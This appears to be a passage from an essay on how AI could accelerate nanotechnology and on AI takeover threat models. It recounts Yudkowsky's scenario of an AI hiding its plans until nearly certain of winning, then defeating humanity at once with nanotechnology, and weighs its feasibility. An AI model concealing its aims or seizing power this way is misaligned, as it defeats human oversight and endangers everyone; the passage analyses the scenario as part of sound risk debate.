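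A computer can check a step in a proof in seconds, but a new bearing may have to run for months to show how it wears out. Suppose a new machine takes ten weeks to develop, with eight for design and two for building and testing. If AI cuts the design time to an hour, development becomes about five times as fast. After that, better designers won't make it noticeably faster unless building and testing also speed up.

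AI might shorten the wait for the first nanofactory only moderately but shorten the period after it a great deal, which would make the eventual change steeper. Before anyone has a nanofactory, every experiment is slow, like the one at Oak Ridge, which made one move a minute. A nanofactory can make a prototype in hours, so a fast designer becomes much more useful. AI would also widen a lead more if only one group had AI that good, because if several did, each could fill its own library of designs.

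An AI acting on its own account might avoid a visible lead. In a 2021 exchange with the investor Jaan Tallinn (published by Bensinger, Tallinn and Yudkowsky), Yudkowsky described an AI that conceals its plans until it is almost certain to win, then uses nanotechnology to defeat everybody at once. The takeover would be sudden for its victims even if the preparations had taken a long time. Tallinn saw no obvious flaw in the scenario but wanted others to challenge it.

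One weakness of the scenario is that it takes mastery of nanotechnology almost for granted. Yudkowsky thought the assumptions in Drexler's *Nanosystems* were properly cautious except on debugging, where Drexler assumed that a broken part would fail at once, visibly and without damaging anything else. An AI that relied on molecular machines would also have to debug them, and do so in secret. Yudkowsky expects a mind far above the human level to need few experiments. A sceptic would answer that no amount of thought can replace measurements nobody has made. There is little evidence either way, because nobody has seen such a mind try to build an unfamiliar machine.

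Unlike a government that took over the world, an AI that had got rid of people would have no human workers. It would have to keep its own power stations, mines and chip plants running, which requires closure for a whole economy. Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* discusses whether robot bodies or the intelligence to operate them would be scarcer, and mentions production of about 10,000 robots a year. If output started at that level and doubled annually, the total built would pass 100 million in the fourteenth year. Without a working nanofactory, an AI that meant to replace humanity would have to wait for a buildup like that, and people would see it happening.
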